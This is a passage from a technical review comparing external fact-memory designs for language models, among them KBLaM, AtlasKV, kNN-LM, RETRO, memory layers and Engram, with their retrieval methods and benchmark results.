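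Wang and colleagues also trained on 8 million questions, counting repeats, while Yu and colleagues had a set of 150,000 and used a different language model and sentence encoder. Yu and colleagues' formula for KBLaM's attention also lacks the correction that stops a large store from outweighing the question. If they ran KBLaM without it, the question would have had little influence on the later layers once the store held thousands of entries, and the queries in those layers would have been poor. Their result therefore tests KBLaM under unfavorable conditions.

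Huang and colleagues also found a steep decline when they retrained KBLaM with a small encoder and tested it on the Enron emails. With 10,000 facts in the store, the right one ranked first 7% to 9% of the time, depending on the length of training. With a larger encoder, this rose to 21%. They appear to have trained on no more than 200,000 questions, so their version may also be weaker than the original. The claim that KBLaM can handle 10,000 facts is well supported for facts that resemble its training data, but neither team could reproduce it on other facts.

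### Training one layer to pick the facts

KBLaM's training rewards right answers, and the model learns from this where to direct its attention. Wang and colleagues considered rewarding attention to the right fact directly, but thought this could do harm because it was unclear which tokens, layers or attention heads (the parallel sets of queries and keys within a layer) to train this way.

Yu and colleagues chose the layer by experiment. They first used the same kind of training as KBLaM, on stores of up to 100 entries. Then they gave the right facts to one layer at a time, gave random wrong facts to all the others, and checked whether the model could still answer. Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, did best when the 25th layer had the right facts, and this was still the best layer when they changed the sentence encoder. In Llama 3 8B the best layer was the 30th of 32, much later than the 15th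 layer that Wang and colleagues had singled out. Wang and colleagues had picked the layer with the clearest attention pattern, while Yu and colleagues measured each layer's effect on the answer.

A second round of training then teaches the chosen layer to rank the facts. Let $\bar{a}_i$ be the score of entry $i$, averaged over the tokens of the question. For each needed entry $j$, training adds the penalty

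$$\mathcal{L}_j = -\log \frac{\exp(\bar{a}_j/T)}{\exp(\bar{a}_j/T) + \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}} \exp(\bar{a}_i/T)}$$

The sum covers only the wrong entries that ranked in the top 100 out of 1,000, so the model learns from those it is most likely to confuse with the right one. Setting the constant $T$ to 0.05 multiplies every difference in score by 20, so if the right entry leads a wrong one by 0.1, that lead becomes 2.

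When SR-KI answers a question, the chosen layer keeps the 100 entries with the highest scores, and later layers use only those. Each earlier layer picks its own 100, but these choices hardly matter. When Yu and colleagues replaced the facts in the earlier layers with random ones, the results were about as good.

Recall at 10 was 98% with 1,000 entries, 93% with 10,000 and 89% with 40,000. With 40,000 entries, 96% of the needed entries were among the 100 that SR-KI keeps. The questions in these tests used the same names and relations as the store. When Yu and colleagues used other names for the same things, recall at 10 with 40,000 entries fell to 78%.

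An ordinary search program does nearly as well. The table gives a stricter measure, the share of needed entries that ranked in the top two for a question about one fact, or in the top four for a question about two. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search compares the question with each entry, using the same encoder as SR-KI with no further training.

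| Entries in the store | KBLaM | BM25 | Embedding search | SR-KI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 77% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 68% | 93% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 84% | 87% |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 36% | 71% | 80% |

KBLaM starts from the same embeddings as the search program, which finds 84% of the needed entries among 10,000. The embeddings therefore already contain the information needed to find the right fact, but KBLaM's learned matrices fail to use it. SR-KI's training recovers that information and does a few points better than the search program. Its lead at 40,000 entries comes largely from questions about two different entities, where it scores 59% and embedding search scores 40%. A single embedding has to represent both halves of such a question, so a program that searched for each half separately might close much of the gap.

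Ranking the right entry near the top matters less than including it among the entries selected. In one variant, Yu and colleagues gave each entry the highest score found among its neighbours in the list. This blurred the exact ranks, and recall at 10 with 40,000 entries fell from 89% to 34%. But recall at 100 fell only from 96% to 90%, and the model's answers improved.

SR-KI does less work once it has narrowed down the entries, but it must first score every one. The 40,000 entries fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory. A store of millions needs a way to find the best keys without scoring them all.

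### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

Search engines face the same problem. To find the best match among a billion keys of 384 numbers each, a program that checks every key performs 384 billion multiplications per query. Approximate nearest-neighbour search does far less work and accepts that it will sometimes miss the best match. "Nearest" and "highest-scored" mean the same thing here if all keys have the same length, because

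$$\lVert q-k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\,q \cdot k$$

and the only part that then differs between keys is $q \cdot k$.

One common method sorts the keys into clusters in advance. A million keys might form 1,000 clusters of about 1,000 keys, and the centre of each cluster is the average of its key vectors. The program compares the query with the 1,000 centres, then with the keys in the ten closest clusters. That takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. The program misses the best key if that key lies near the edge of a cluster it did not search. Searching more clusters lowers this risk but takes longer.

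Another method links each key to some of its near neighbours. The program starts at one key, moves to the neighbour closest to the query, and repeats until no neighbour is closer. It can get stuck at a key that is closer to the query than all its neighbours but is not the closest overall, so practical versions follow several paths at once. Programs can also compress the vectors to short codes, which saves memory but makes similar keys harder to tell apart.

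All these methods can only find the key with the highest score. If the encoder gives a wrong fact the highest score, even a perfect search returns the wrong fact.

### A tree of keys inside the model

Huang and colleagues' AtlasKV applies the clustering idea inside KBLaM-style attention. It arranges the keys in a three-level tree. The bottom level has one key for each fact, and each key in the upper levels is the average of a cluster of keys one level down. With a billion facts, each cluster has about 1,000 keys, so the middle level has about a million keys and the top level has about 1,000.

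The model scores the 1,000 top keys and keeps the best 128. These lead to 128,000 middle keys, of which it keeps 64. Those lead to 64,000 facts, and the best 16 take part in attention. It scores 193,000 keys in all, about one for every 5,200 facts in the store. In general the number is

$$(1 + 128 + 64)\sqrt[3]{M}$$

so a store with a thousand times as many facts needs only ten times as many comparisons.

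With this method, AtlasKV needs less than 20 gigabytes of GPU memory for a billion facts. The remaining keys and values stay in the computer's ordinary memory or on disk until the model needs them. With the smaller of the two encoders that Huang and colleagues used, a billion keys at two bytes per number take up 768 gigabytes, and the values take up the same amount. But moving keys back and forth takes time. For 10,000 facts, an answer took 6.2 seconds with the tree and 2.1 seconds without it. The tree becomes worthwhile only when the keys no longer fit on the GPU.

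Huang and colleagues measured memory use for up to a billion facts, but their main accuracy tests go up to only 10,000. The table shows how often the right fact ranked first at that size.

| Source of the 10,000 facts | KBLaM | AtlasKV with the tree | AtlasKV scoring every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 7–9% | 22% | 27% |
| Scientific papers | 0% | 16% | 47% |
| Web pages | 4% | 40% | 62% |

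All of these percentages are multiples of 1/55, so each test probably used 55 questions. With so few questions, a score of 16% could reflect a true rate from about 9% to 28%. The right fact was among the top five more often, between 33% and 55% of the time with the tree.

The last two columns separate the two kinds of error. On the scientific papers, the right fact failed to rank first for 53% of questions even when the model scored every key, so the keys and queries themselves were at fault. The tree lost a further 31 points. Both errors should grow with the store, because there are more wrong facts to outrank and the tree discards a larger share of the keys:

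| Level of the tree | 10,000 facts: scored, then kept | A billion facts: scored, then kept |
|---|---|---|
| Top | about 22, all kept | 1,000, then 128 |
| Middle | about 460, then 64 | 128,000, then 64 |
| Bottom | about 1,400, then 16 | 64,000, then 16 |

At 10,000 facts, the top level has fewer than 128 keys, so it discards none of them. By Huang and colleagues' formula, it starts discarding keys only when the store passes about two million facts. The accuracy tests therefore don't cover this discarding step, which a billion-fact search depends on.

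One of their side experiments suggests that this step could reduce accuracy. They varied the number of top-level keys that the search keeps, again with 10,000 facts from web pages. Keeping 128 gave the same results as keeping 64, presumably because there were no more than 64 to keep. When the search kept only 32, the share of questions with the right fact in the top five fell from 50% to 10%. The results are noisy, and one setting with 8 top-level keys scored 58%, but most settings showed a steep drop. Keeping more top-level keys also improved accuracy considerably in a test with 100,000 facts.

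AtlasKV can hold a billion facts, but it is unknown how often it would find the right one. The results at 10,000 facts give little reason for optimism. Huang and colleagues list the loss of precision among the method's limitations and suggest training separate attention heads for each level of the tree. This could help, because the current heads have to recognise both single facts and averages of a thousand facts.

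### Facts that differ only in a detail

The number of facts matters less than how much they resemble one another. In Zahn and Chana's tests, ordinary embedding search made no errors with 10,000 drug facts, each with its own combination of names. They then built a collection of 40 documents, in ten groups of four nearly identical documents. In one group, the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits the protein EGFR at a concentration of 10 nanomolar in a 2019 phase 1 trial, 20 in a 2020 phase 2 trial, and 50 in a 2021 phase 3 trial. Within a group, the embeddings had an average similarity of 0.977. The search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, no better than picking one of the four at random.

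A language model can tell such facts apart when they are in its prompt. Zahn and Chana gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 1,000 facts about drugs and gene mutations, many of which differed only in the name of the mutation and had similarities above 0.95. The model answered every question correctly. In a prompt, the tokens that name the mutation have their own keys, whereas a single embedding mostly records what the facts have in common.

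Zahn and Chana match exact words when documents are too similar for embeddings to separate. Their program first retrieves candidates by embedding and computes the average similarity between them. If the average is above 0.85, it extracts key terms from the question and adds 0.5 to a document's score for each term the document shares. With this step, the right document ranked first every time.

The threshold also prevents harm to other searches. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the candidates had an average similarity of only 0.47, too low to trigger word matching, so the program left the ranking unchanged. When Zahn and Chana applied word matching to every question regardless of similarity, a standard measure of ranking quality on SciFact fell from 0.645 to 0.619. The perfect score on the near-identical documents comes from 40 documents that they wrote for the test, so it shows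 that the method can work but not how reliable it would be on a real collection.

The Knowledge Objects database finds facts by subject and relation, without using similarity. A hash function always turns the same subject and relation into the same fixed-length code, so the database can go straight to the entry whether it holds a hundred facts or a million. If the entry does not exist, the lookup returns no result, whereas a similarity search returns the closest wrong fact.

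Exact keys work only if they include the detail that distinguishes similar facts. All three erlotinib sentences have the same subject and the same relation, the strength of the drug against EGFR, so a key made from those two parts would give them the same code. The key would also need the year or the phase of the trial.

A newer system matches names by similarity and relations exactly. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) trains a language model to request facts as it generates text. Each request consists of a name, such as "Paris", and a special token for the relation, such as population. A nearest-neighbour index returns the ten entities whose embeddings are closest to the name. A small language model then uses the surrounding text to pick one, so it can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. The program looks up that entity and relation in the knowledge base and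 inserts the stored answer, or a marker that the lookup failed.

KARLA works with YAGO, a general knowledge base with millions of triples. Crespin and colleagues argue that KBLaM suits only small knowledge bases, because it attends to every fact. KARLA's index has to distinguish between entities, which is easier than distinguishing between dozens of facts about the same entity. The model chooses the relation from a list of 99, so it cannot choose one that the knowledge base lacks. This depends on a tidy knowledge base with few relations, whereas AtlasKV's facts, which a program extracted from text, have thousands of relations. When several answers fit, such as the awards that Elvis Presley won, KARLA picks one at random. That is fine for a sentence where any of his awards would do, but not for a question about a particular year.

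### How much one embedding can distinguish

There is also a mathematical limit on what embedding search can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a collection of $n$ documents and ask whether every possible set of $k$ documents could be the top result for some query. They require each document in the set to outscore each document outside it by at least $2\gamma$. If the embeddings have $d$ numbers and a length of 1, this is possible only when

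$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The left side counts the possible sets. The right side limits how many queries can return different sets, because such queries must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a space of $d$ dimensions can hold only a limited number of points that far apart.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million documents, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair, 425 to return every set of 100, and 3,296 to return every set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096 dimensions, and those for web search usually have fewer than 1,000. The real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, without any text or encoder, and found that returning all pairs among 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with the formula's minimum of 4.

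This limit is harmless for most questions to a fact memory. Answering where Darwin was born takes one fact, and for $k = 1$ the formula requires only 6 dimensions for a million facts and 9 for a billion. The limit matters more for questions with many answers, such as which drugs act on a certain protein, but a store only has to return the sets of facts that people ask for, not every possible set of a hundred. The theorem also assumes a single vector for each query, whereas a fact memory inside a transformer compares many queries with each fact, one for every token, head and layer.

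To see whether real encoders have trouble, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The right answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every pair within it. Leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the right profiles even when they returned 100 profiles per question. BM25 was close to perfect because the question and the profile use the same word. In a version with only the 46 profiles, replacing the words in the profiles with synonyms lowered BM25's score by almost 90% and one leading embedding model's score by 39%.

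Embedding size cannot be the main reason for these failures. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the version with 46 profiles, yet models with thousands of dimensions still failed on it. Training an encoder on similar questions raised its recall at 10 only from near zero to 2.8%. Later work supports this conclusion. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the best possible embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. This is compatible with Weller and colleagues' theorem, whose minimum dimension also grows logarithmically with $n$ when $k$ is fixed. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two further studies that found geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT. It also proves that even when a good encoder exists, finding it can be very hard for a broad class of learning methods.

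A developer can work around a weak encoder by using it only for a first selection and having a stronger model read the candidates. KARLA does this when it chooses among ten entities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly, while the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right profiles in the top two. But the second model can choose only from the first selection, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that common encoders have blind spots, which are entities they repeatedly fail to retrieve. A small trained classifier can predict these blind spots from the embeddings, so a developer could identify many of the affected entities in advance and also store them under exact keys.

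## Can the memory hold text or learned vectors instead of written facts?

A person or program must write a triple before it can enter a fact memory, and much of what people write about the world never becomes a triple. FILM's 1.54 million Wikidata triples were enough to answer only about half of the questions in WebQuestionsSP. Two other kinds of memory don't need triples. One keeps the text itself, encoded so that a model can search it. The other holds vectors that the model learns in training, none of which is built from a written fact.

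These memories also differ in how an entry affects the prediction. An entry can change the probabilities at the end of the computation, or change the vectors inside the model, which later layers then process.

### A store of next words

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced kNN-LM, short for "k nearest neighbours language model", which adds a store of examples to an ordinary trained transformer. To build the store, a program runs the model once over a body of text. At every position it saves a key, which is a vector of 1,024 numbers that the model computes from the preceding text, and a value, which is the next word. The sentence "Charles Darwin was born in Shrewsbury" yields one entry per word, and the last entry pairs the vector for "Charles Darwin was born in" with "Shrewsbury".

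To predict a word, the model computes the same kind of vector for the text so far, $x$, and finds the $k$ closest keys. If $d_i$ is the squared distance to key $i$, the store gives word $y$ the probability

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}$$

and the final prediction mixes this with the model's own:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

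Suppose the three closest keys lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, and their values are "Shrewsbury", "Shrewsbury" and "London". The store then gives Shrewsbury 91% and London 9%. If the model alone gives Shrewsbury 10% and London 40%, the combined prediction depends on $\lambda$. At 0.25, the best setting on a Wikipedia benchmark, London is still ahead, by 32% to 30%. At 0.65, the best setting when the store covered a different kind of text from the training data, Shrewsbury leads by 63% to 20%. FILM sets its mixing weight separately for each question, but kNN-LM uses the same $\lambda$ for every word, whether or not the word depends on a fact.

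The store lowered perplexity on the Wikipedia benchmark from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it held only text from the model's own training data. So the model was better at recognising that two contexts were alike than at recalling what came after them. A store could also replace some training. A model trained on 100 million tokens reached a perplexity of 13.73 with a store of 3 billion tokens, while the same kind of model trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17.

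Khandelwal and colleagues read through the cases where the store helped most and found many names, facts and near-copies of stored sentences. This is encouraging for factual accuracy, though better next-word prediction does not guarantee better long texts.

The store is very large because every token gets an entry, including each "of" and "the". Even with each key compressed to 64 bytes, the keys for 3 billion tokens take up about 190 gigabytes, while the model's 247 million weights take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes each. The program also has to search the store for every token it writes.

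### Stored passages and stored mentions

*Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens* (Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes RETRO, which stores passages instead of single words. RETRO splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. The key for each chunk is an embedding from a frozen encoder, and the value is the chunk's text and the 64 tokens that followed it. A store of 1.75 trillion tokens therefore needs about 27 billion entries, while kNN-LM would need 1.75 trillion.

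Each time RETRO finishes a chunk of text, it searches for similar chunks, and a small transformer encodes the ones it finds. The main model then reads them through cross-attention, where the queries come from the text being written and the keys and values come from the retrieved passages. These passages have their own softmax, so they take no attention weight away from the prompt. They also enter the computation at several layers, so the model can combine them with the rest of the text, whereas retrieval in kNN-LM can only raise or lower the probabilities of words.

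The delay between search and use is a weakness. A search based on one chunk can only help the model predict the next one. If a text introduces Darwin and gives his birthplace in the same 64-token chunk, passages about Darwin arrive too late to help predict the birthplace.

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text about as well as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a broad collection of test texts. Part of the gain from retrieval came from test passages that also appeared, wholly or partly, in the store, but Borgeaud and colleagues found that some gain remained on passages with little overlap.

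*Mention Memory* (de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues, 2022) describes TOME, a Google model that is closer to the fact memories of earlier sections. The entries in its memory are mentions, the places in Wikipedia where the text names an entity. An encoder turns each of 150 million mentions, along with its surrounding passage, into a key and a value. When TOME reads a question that names Darwin, it uses its vector for "Darwin" as a query to find the best-matching mentions. It then adds a blend of their values to that vector, and later layers can use the result for a second lookup.

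Entities as Experts stores everything about Darwin in one vector. TOME has a separate entry for each sentence that mentions him, so one entry can describe the voyage of the *Beagle* and another his work on barnacles. De Jong and colleagues found that TOME could answer questions about entities absent from its training data once they had added the relevant mentions to the memory. However, each mention is still a single vector for a whole passage, so it may lose exact names and numbers, as KBLaM's values can.

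### Entries that the model learns

In a memory layer, the keys and values are weights that training adjusts along with all the others. An ordinary transformer layer consists of attention followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately with large matrices. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) replaces the feed-forward network in three layers with a lookup in one shared memory. As in FILM, the lookup keeps only the entries whose keys best match the query $q$ and blends their values. But nobody specifies what an entry in a memory layer should contain, so it may hold a fragment of a fact, a habit of grammar or a mixture of several things.

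Scoring a million keys for every token would take too long, and the clustered indexes used for ordinary search would go out of date each time training moved the keys. Berges and colleagues use product keys, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019. The layer keeps two lists of 1,000 half-keys, $a_i$ and $b_j$. Joining any half-key from the first list to any from the second gives a full key, so the two lists define a million keys, each with its own value. The layer also splits the query into halves $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the score of an entry is a sum:

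$$q \cdot k_{ij} = q_1 \cdot a_i + q_2 \cdot b_j$$

To find the best 32 entries, the layer scores the 2,000 half-keys and keeps the 32 best from each list. It then adds the two scores in each of the $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ possible pairs and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest sums. Since half-keys are half as long as full keys, scoring them takes a thousandth of the multiplications needed to score every full key.

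This shortcut always finds the 32 highest-scoring entries. Suppose half-key $a_i$ ranks 33rd in its list. Each of the 32 half-keys above it, joined to the same $b_j$, makes an entry with a higher score, so the entry $(i,j)$ cannot be in the top 32. AtlasKV's tree of averages does not guarantee this. The shortcut's drawback is that its keys are not independent, because every half-key is part of 1,000 full keys.

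A memory of $M$ entries needs $2\sqrt{M}$ half-keys. The largest memory that Berges and colleagues trained has two lists of 8,192 half-keys, which combine to make 67 million entries. They give its size as 128 billion parameters, but they count a billion as $2^{30}$, so it has about 137 billion parameters by the usual count.

### What memory layers add to factual recall

Berges and colleagues compared memory layers with dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and with mixture-of-experts models, which have several feed-forward networks, or experts, in each layer and use only one or a few per token. Memory layers and experts both add parameters with little extra computation. All the models in the table except Llama 2 started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter design and trained on a trillion tokens. None of them could search for anything. The Natural Questions column shows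 the percentage of exactly correct answers, while TriviaQA scores also include partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| Memory, 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| Memory, 4 million entries | 9.8 billion | 14.4 | 51.2 |
| Memory, 17 million entries | 35.6 billion | 20.1 | 58.7 |
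| Memory, 67 million entries | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B (dense) | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The model with the largest memory scored nearly three times as high as the dense model on Natural Questions and nearly twice as high on TriviaQA. It came close to Llama 2 7B, which took ten times as much computation to train. But the returns were shrinking, as the last fourfold increase in memory size added 103 billion parameters and gained only 0.6 points on one test and 3.5 on the other.

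At equal size, the memory model beat the mixture-of-experts model by 5.5 and 11.4 points, but the mixture-of-experts model was a weak baseline. It had four experts per layer and used one at a time, while current designs have dozens and use several. It also did worse on TriviaQA than the dense model it was meant to improve on.

Memory also helped less when the base model was stronger. Adding 64 billion memory parameters to an 8-billion-parameter base model raised its score after a trillion training tokens from 25.2 to 27.1 on Natural Questions and from 63.6 to 68.2 on TriviaQA. The TriviaQA gain was larger after the first 200 billion tokens, at 5.9 points, which fits Berges and colleagues' view that memory helps a model learn facts faster. A dense model may partly catch up with longer training.

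Replacing more than about three feed-forward networks made the model worse, so a lookup cannot take over all the work of ordinary layers.

### Engram: looking up the last few words

Engram uses the last two or three tokens of the text as a memory address, so it doesn't need to search. Cheng, Tian and colleagues developed it at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and described it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026).

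Suppose the model is reading the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. A program first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "Wales" and "WALES" count as the same. When the model reaches "Wales", the memory uses the sequences "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". Eight hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers, one for each of eight tables, and the model joins the 16 rows into a single vector $e$.

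A hash function can send two unrelated sequences to the same row. Using eight tables reduces the damage, since two sequences that collide in one table will almost certainly have different rows in the others.

The rows depend only on the last few tokens, so they may be irrelevant to the rest of the text. Engram therefore computes a key and a value from $e$ and compares the key with the model's current vector $h$, which already contains information from earlier in the text:

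$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha\, W_V e$$

Here, norm rescales a vector to a standard length. If the number in the brackets is 2, the gate $\alpha$ is 0.88 and most of the value goes through. At −2, the gate is 0.12. The model then adds the output to $h$.

Short word sequences alone are a poor guide to the next word. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed a simple table of word sequences into a transformer's predictions, perplexity improved by only 0.2. Engram probably benefits more from them because its rows are learned vectors that later layers can process, and because its gate can block a row that doesn't fit.

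Since the address depends only on the text, the computer can identify the rows it needs before the model starts processing the text. The tables can stay in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than a GPU's, and the rows arrive while the first layer is still running. Cheng and colleagues attached a table of 100 billion parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and the model generated text only 2.8% more slowly. Product keys don't allow this, because the model must first compute the vector that the query comes from.

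Engram cannot look up a particular fact, though. It retrieves the same rows for "Charles Darwin" whether the question is about his birthplace or his work on barnacles, and the gate can only scale the whole value up or down. Later layers have to pick out the relevant part. In this respect Engram resembles Entities as Experts more than FILM.

### Better reasoning, and a smaller gain in facts

Cheng and colleagues trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. One was a plain mixture of experts with 72 experts to choose from. The other had 55 experts and used the parameters this saved for a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram memory. A third model had the same 55 experts and a larger, 18.5-billion-parameter memory.

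| Test | No memory | 5.7 billion in memory | 18.5 billion in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many about little-known things) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (school and university exams) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

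At equal size, the memory helped most on reasoning and least on the two purest tests of factual recall, which is strange for something that is supposed to store facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model without a memory spends its first layers putting names together. In a published example, one model's vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first stood for a country, then for a title, and only by the sixth layer for Diana herself. A lookup does much of this work at once and leaves the remaining layers free for other work. Their measurements support this, since the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a memory.

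They then switched off the memory in the finished model. The model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They conclude that the model stores its facts mainly in Engram.

The test shows where the facts are stored but reveals little about how many the memory added. With the memory off, the TriviaQA score drops from 50.7 to about 15, but the model that never had a memory scored 48.8. That model had learned nearly the same facts without one, so most of the facts in the Engram memory would otherwise have been stored in the model's other weights.

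### How much memory and how much computation

Cheng and colleagues varied how a model divided its spare parameters, the ones a given token doesn't use, between experts and memory. They kept the total number of parameters and the number active for each token fixed. Prediction error was lowest with 20% to 25% of the spare parameters in memory, at both model sizes they tried. With too little memory, the model has to rebuild common phrases by computation, and with too much, it has too few experts to process what it has looked up. Error rose fairly slowly away from the optimum, and a model with 60% of its spare parameters in memory still did about as well as one with none.

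*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports less favourable results. The team repeated the fixed-budget experiment and also found the lowest prediction error with a quarter of the parameters in memory. But scores on knowledge and reasoning tests did not clearly improve over those of a model with no memory. The MMLU score, for example, was 68.3 without memory and 67.7 with it. The team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 for Cheng and colleagues' models, so longer training may erase some of the benefit, though neither team tested this.

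When the Qwen Team added memory on top of a full set of experts, MMLU rose from 62.8 to 64.7 with tables of about 12 million entries. It then stayed level, even though larger tables kept lowering the prediction error. Scores on Chinese knowledge tests kept improving up to the largest size, 50 million entries. Even a modest gain can be worthwhile, because a table in ordinary memory takes few resources to run.

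Both companies have since released models with such memories. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and a further 51 billion in its tables. According to DeepSeek (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and a further 196 billion in Engram tables, and it also looks up sequences of four tokens. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler method that averages the rows with the token's own embedding before the first layer and has no gate. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, that kind of averaging gained less than Engram from the same amount of memory.

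Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, set every table row to zero in the two released models. On PopQA, DeepSeek's score fell from 52.4% to 15.6% and Qwen's from 39.6% to 26.7%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong. Like the earlier switch-off test, this measures how much these models rely on their tables. A model trained without tables would have lost far less.

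The tables matter most for obscure facts. When DeepSeek's model is asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, a little-known novel, it opens its gate widest on the pieces of the title and hardly at all on words such as "the". With the tables intact, it correctly answers Anthony Burgess. After Chen and colleagues rounded every number in the tables to about one bit, it answered Ellen Gilchrist, another novelist. The rounding lowered the score by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of PopQA's subjects and by only 1.5 on the most popular quarter.

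Overall, though, rounding the tables lowered the model's score by 3.9 points, about a tenth of what it loses without the tables, and shrank them from 203 gigabytes to about 26. Much of the space in the original tables therefore holds detail the model hardly needs to answer these questions.

### Correcting one fact

The memories in this section differ greatly in how far a person can inspect and change them.

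| Memory | One entry | How it enters the prediction | What correcting a fact involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | A context and its next word | Mixed into the final probabilities | Changing every entry that gives the old answer |
| RETRO | A passage and its continuation | Cross-attention at several layers | Rewriting the passages and their embeddings |
| TOME | An encoded mention of an entity | Added to the model's vectors | Rewriting the passages and encoding them again |
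| Memory layers | A learned key and value | Takes the place of a feed-forward network | Further training, since no entry is known to hold the fact |
| Engram | A learned row for short token sequences | Added to the model's vectors through a gate | Further training of rows that also hold other facts |

With stored text, an editor can see which sentence an entry came from and can delete everything that came from a faulty document. Correcting a fact still takes more work than correcting a triple, because a popular fact may appear in thousands of sentences, and the old answer stays in the store unless all of them are changed.

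Even a perfectly corrected store may not change the model's answer. Suppose every neighbour that kNN-LM retrieves gives the new answer and $\lambda$ is 0.25, so the store adds 25 percentage points to the new answer's probability. If the model's weights give the old answer more than a third of the probability and the new one almost none, the old answer ends up with more than $0.75 \times 1/3 = 25\%$ and remains more likely.

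Learned entries are hard to edit one fact at a time. An editor can calculate which rows Engram reads for "Charles Darwin". In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it reads 16 rows of 256 numbers each. But those 4,096 numbers reflect whatever information about Darwin was useful in training, and nobody knows which of them make Shrewsbury more likely than London. Other sequences also use these rows. The model's merged vocabulary allows nearly 10 billion two-token sequences, or about 600 for each row of a table with 16 million rows, although most of these sequences never occur in real text. Setting the rows to zero would remove much more than one fact about Darwin, and might not remove that fact if the model's other weights also hold it.

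A developer could instead retrain only the affected rows on the corrected fact. This is a form of model editing, and it has the difficulty that Pinter and Elhadad describe, because facts that follow from the corrected one may be stored in other rows or in the rest of the model. Berges and colleagues hope that updating only a few entries at a time will let models learn continually and forget less, but they did not test this.

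Learned memories therefore suit the large body of knowledge that rarely changes and that nobody has time to write down as facts. They are poorly suited to facts that someone must be able to check and replace, such as a drug's current dosage or the name of a prime minister. For those facts, a developer still needs a store that people can read and a model that actually uses it.

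## Can a model be trained to look facts up rather than memorise them?

A model with an external store may still answer from its weights, because ordinary training rewards it for memorising every fact in its text, including those in the store. Researchers at Cornell University have trained limited memory language models without rewarding them for predicting marked facts from memory. The models learn to request these facts from a store and copy the results.

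### What a fact costs in weights

Memorising has a minimum cost that follows from counting. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, consider a table of $n$ people, each with the same attributes, such as birthplace and occupation. If attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values, there are $\left(\prod_a |V_a|\right)^n$ ways to fill in the table. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings, and it needs a different setting for every possible table. Taking logarithms gives

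$$P \ge \frac{n}{b} \sum_a \log_2 |V_a|$$

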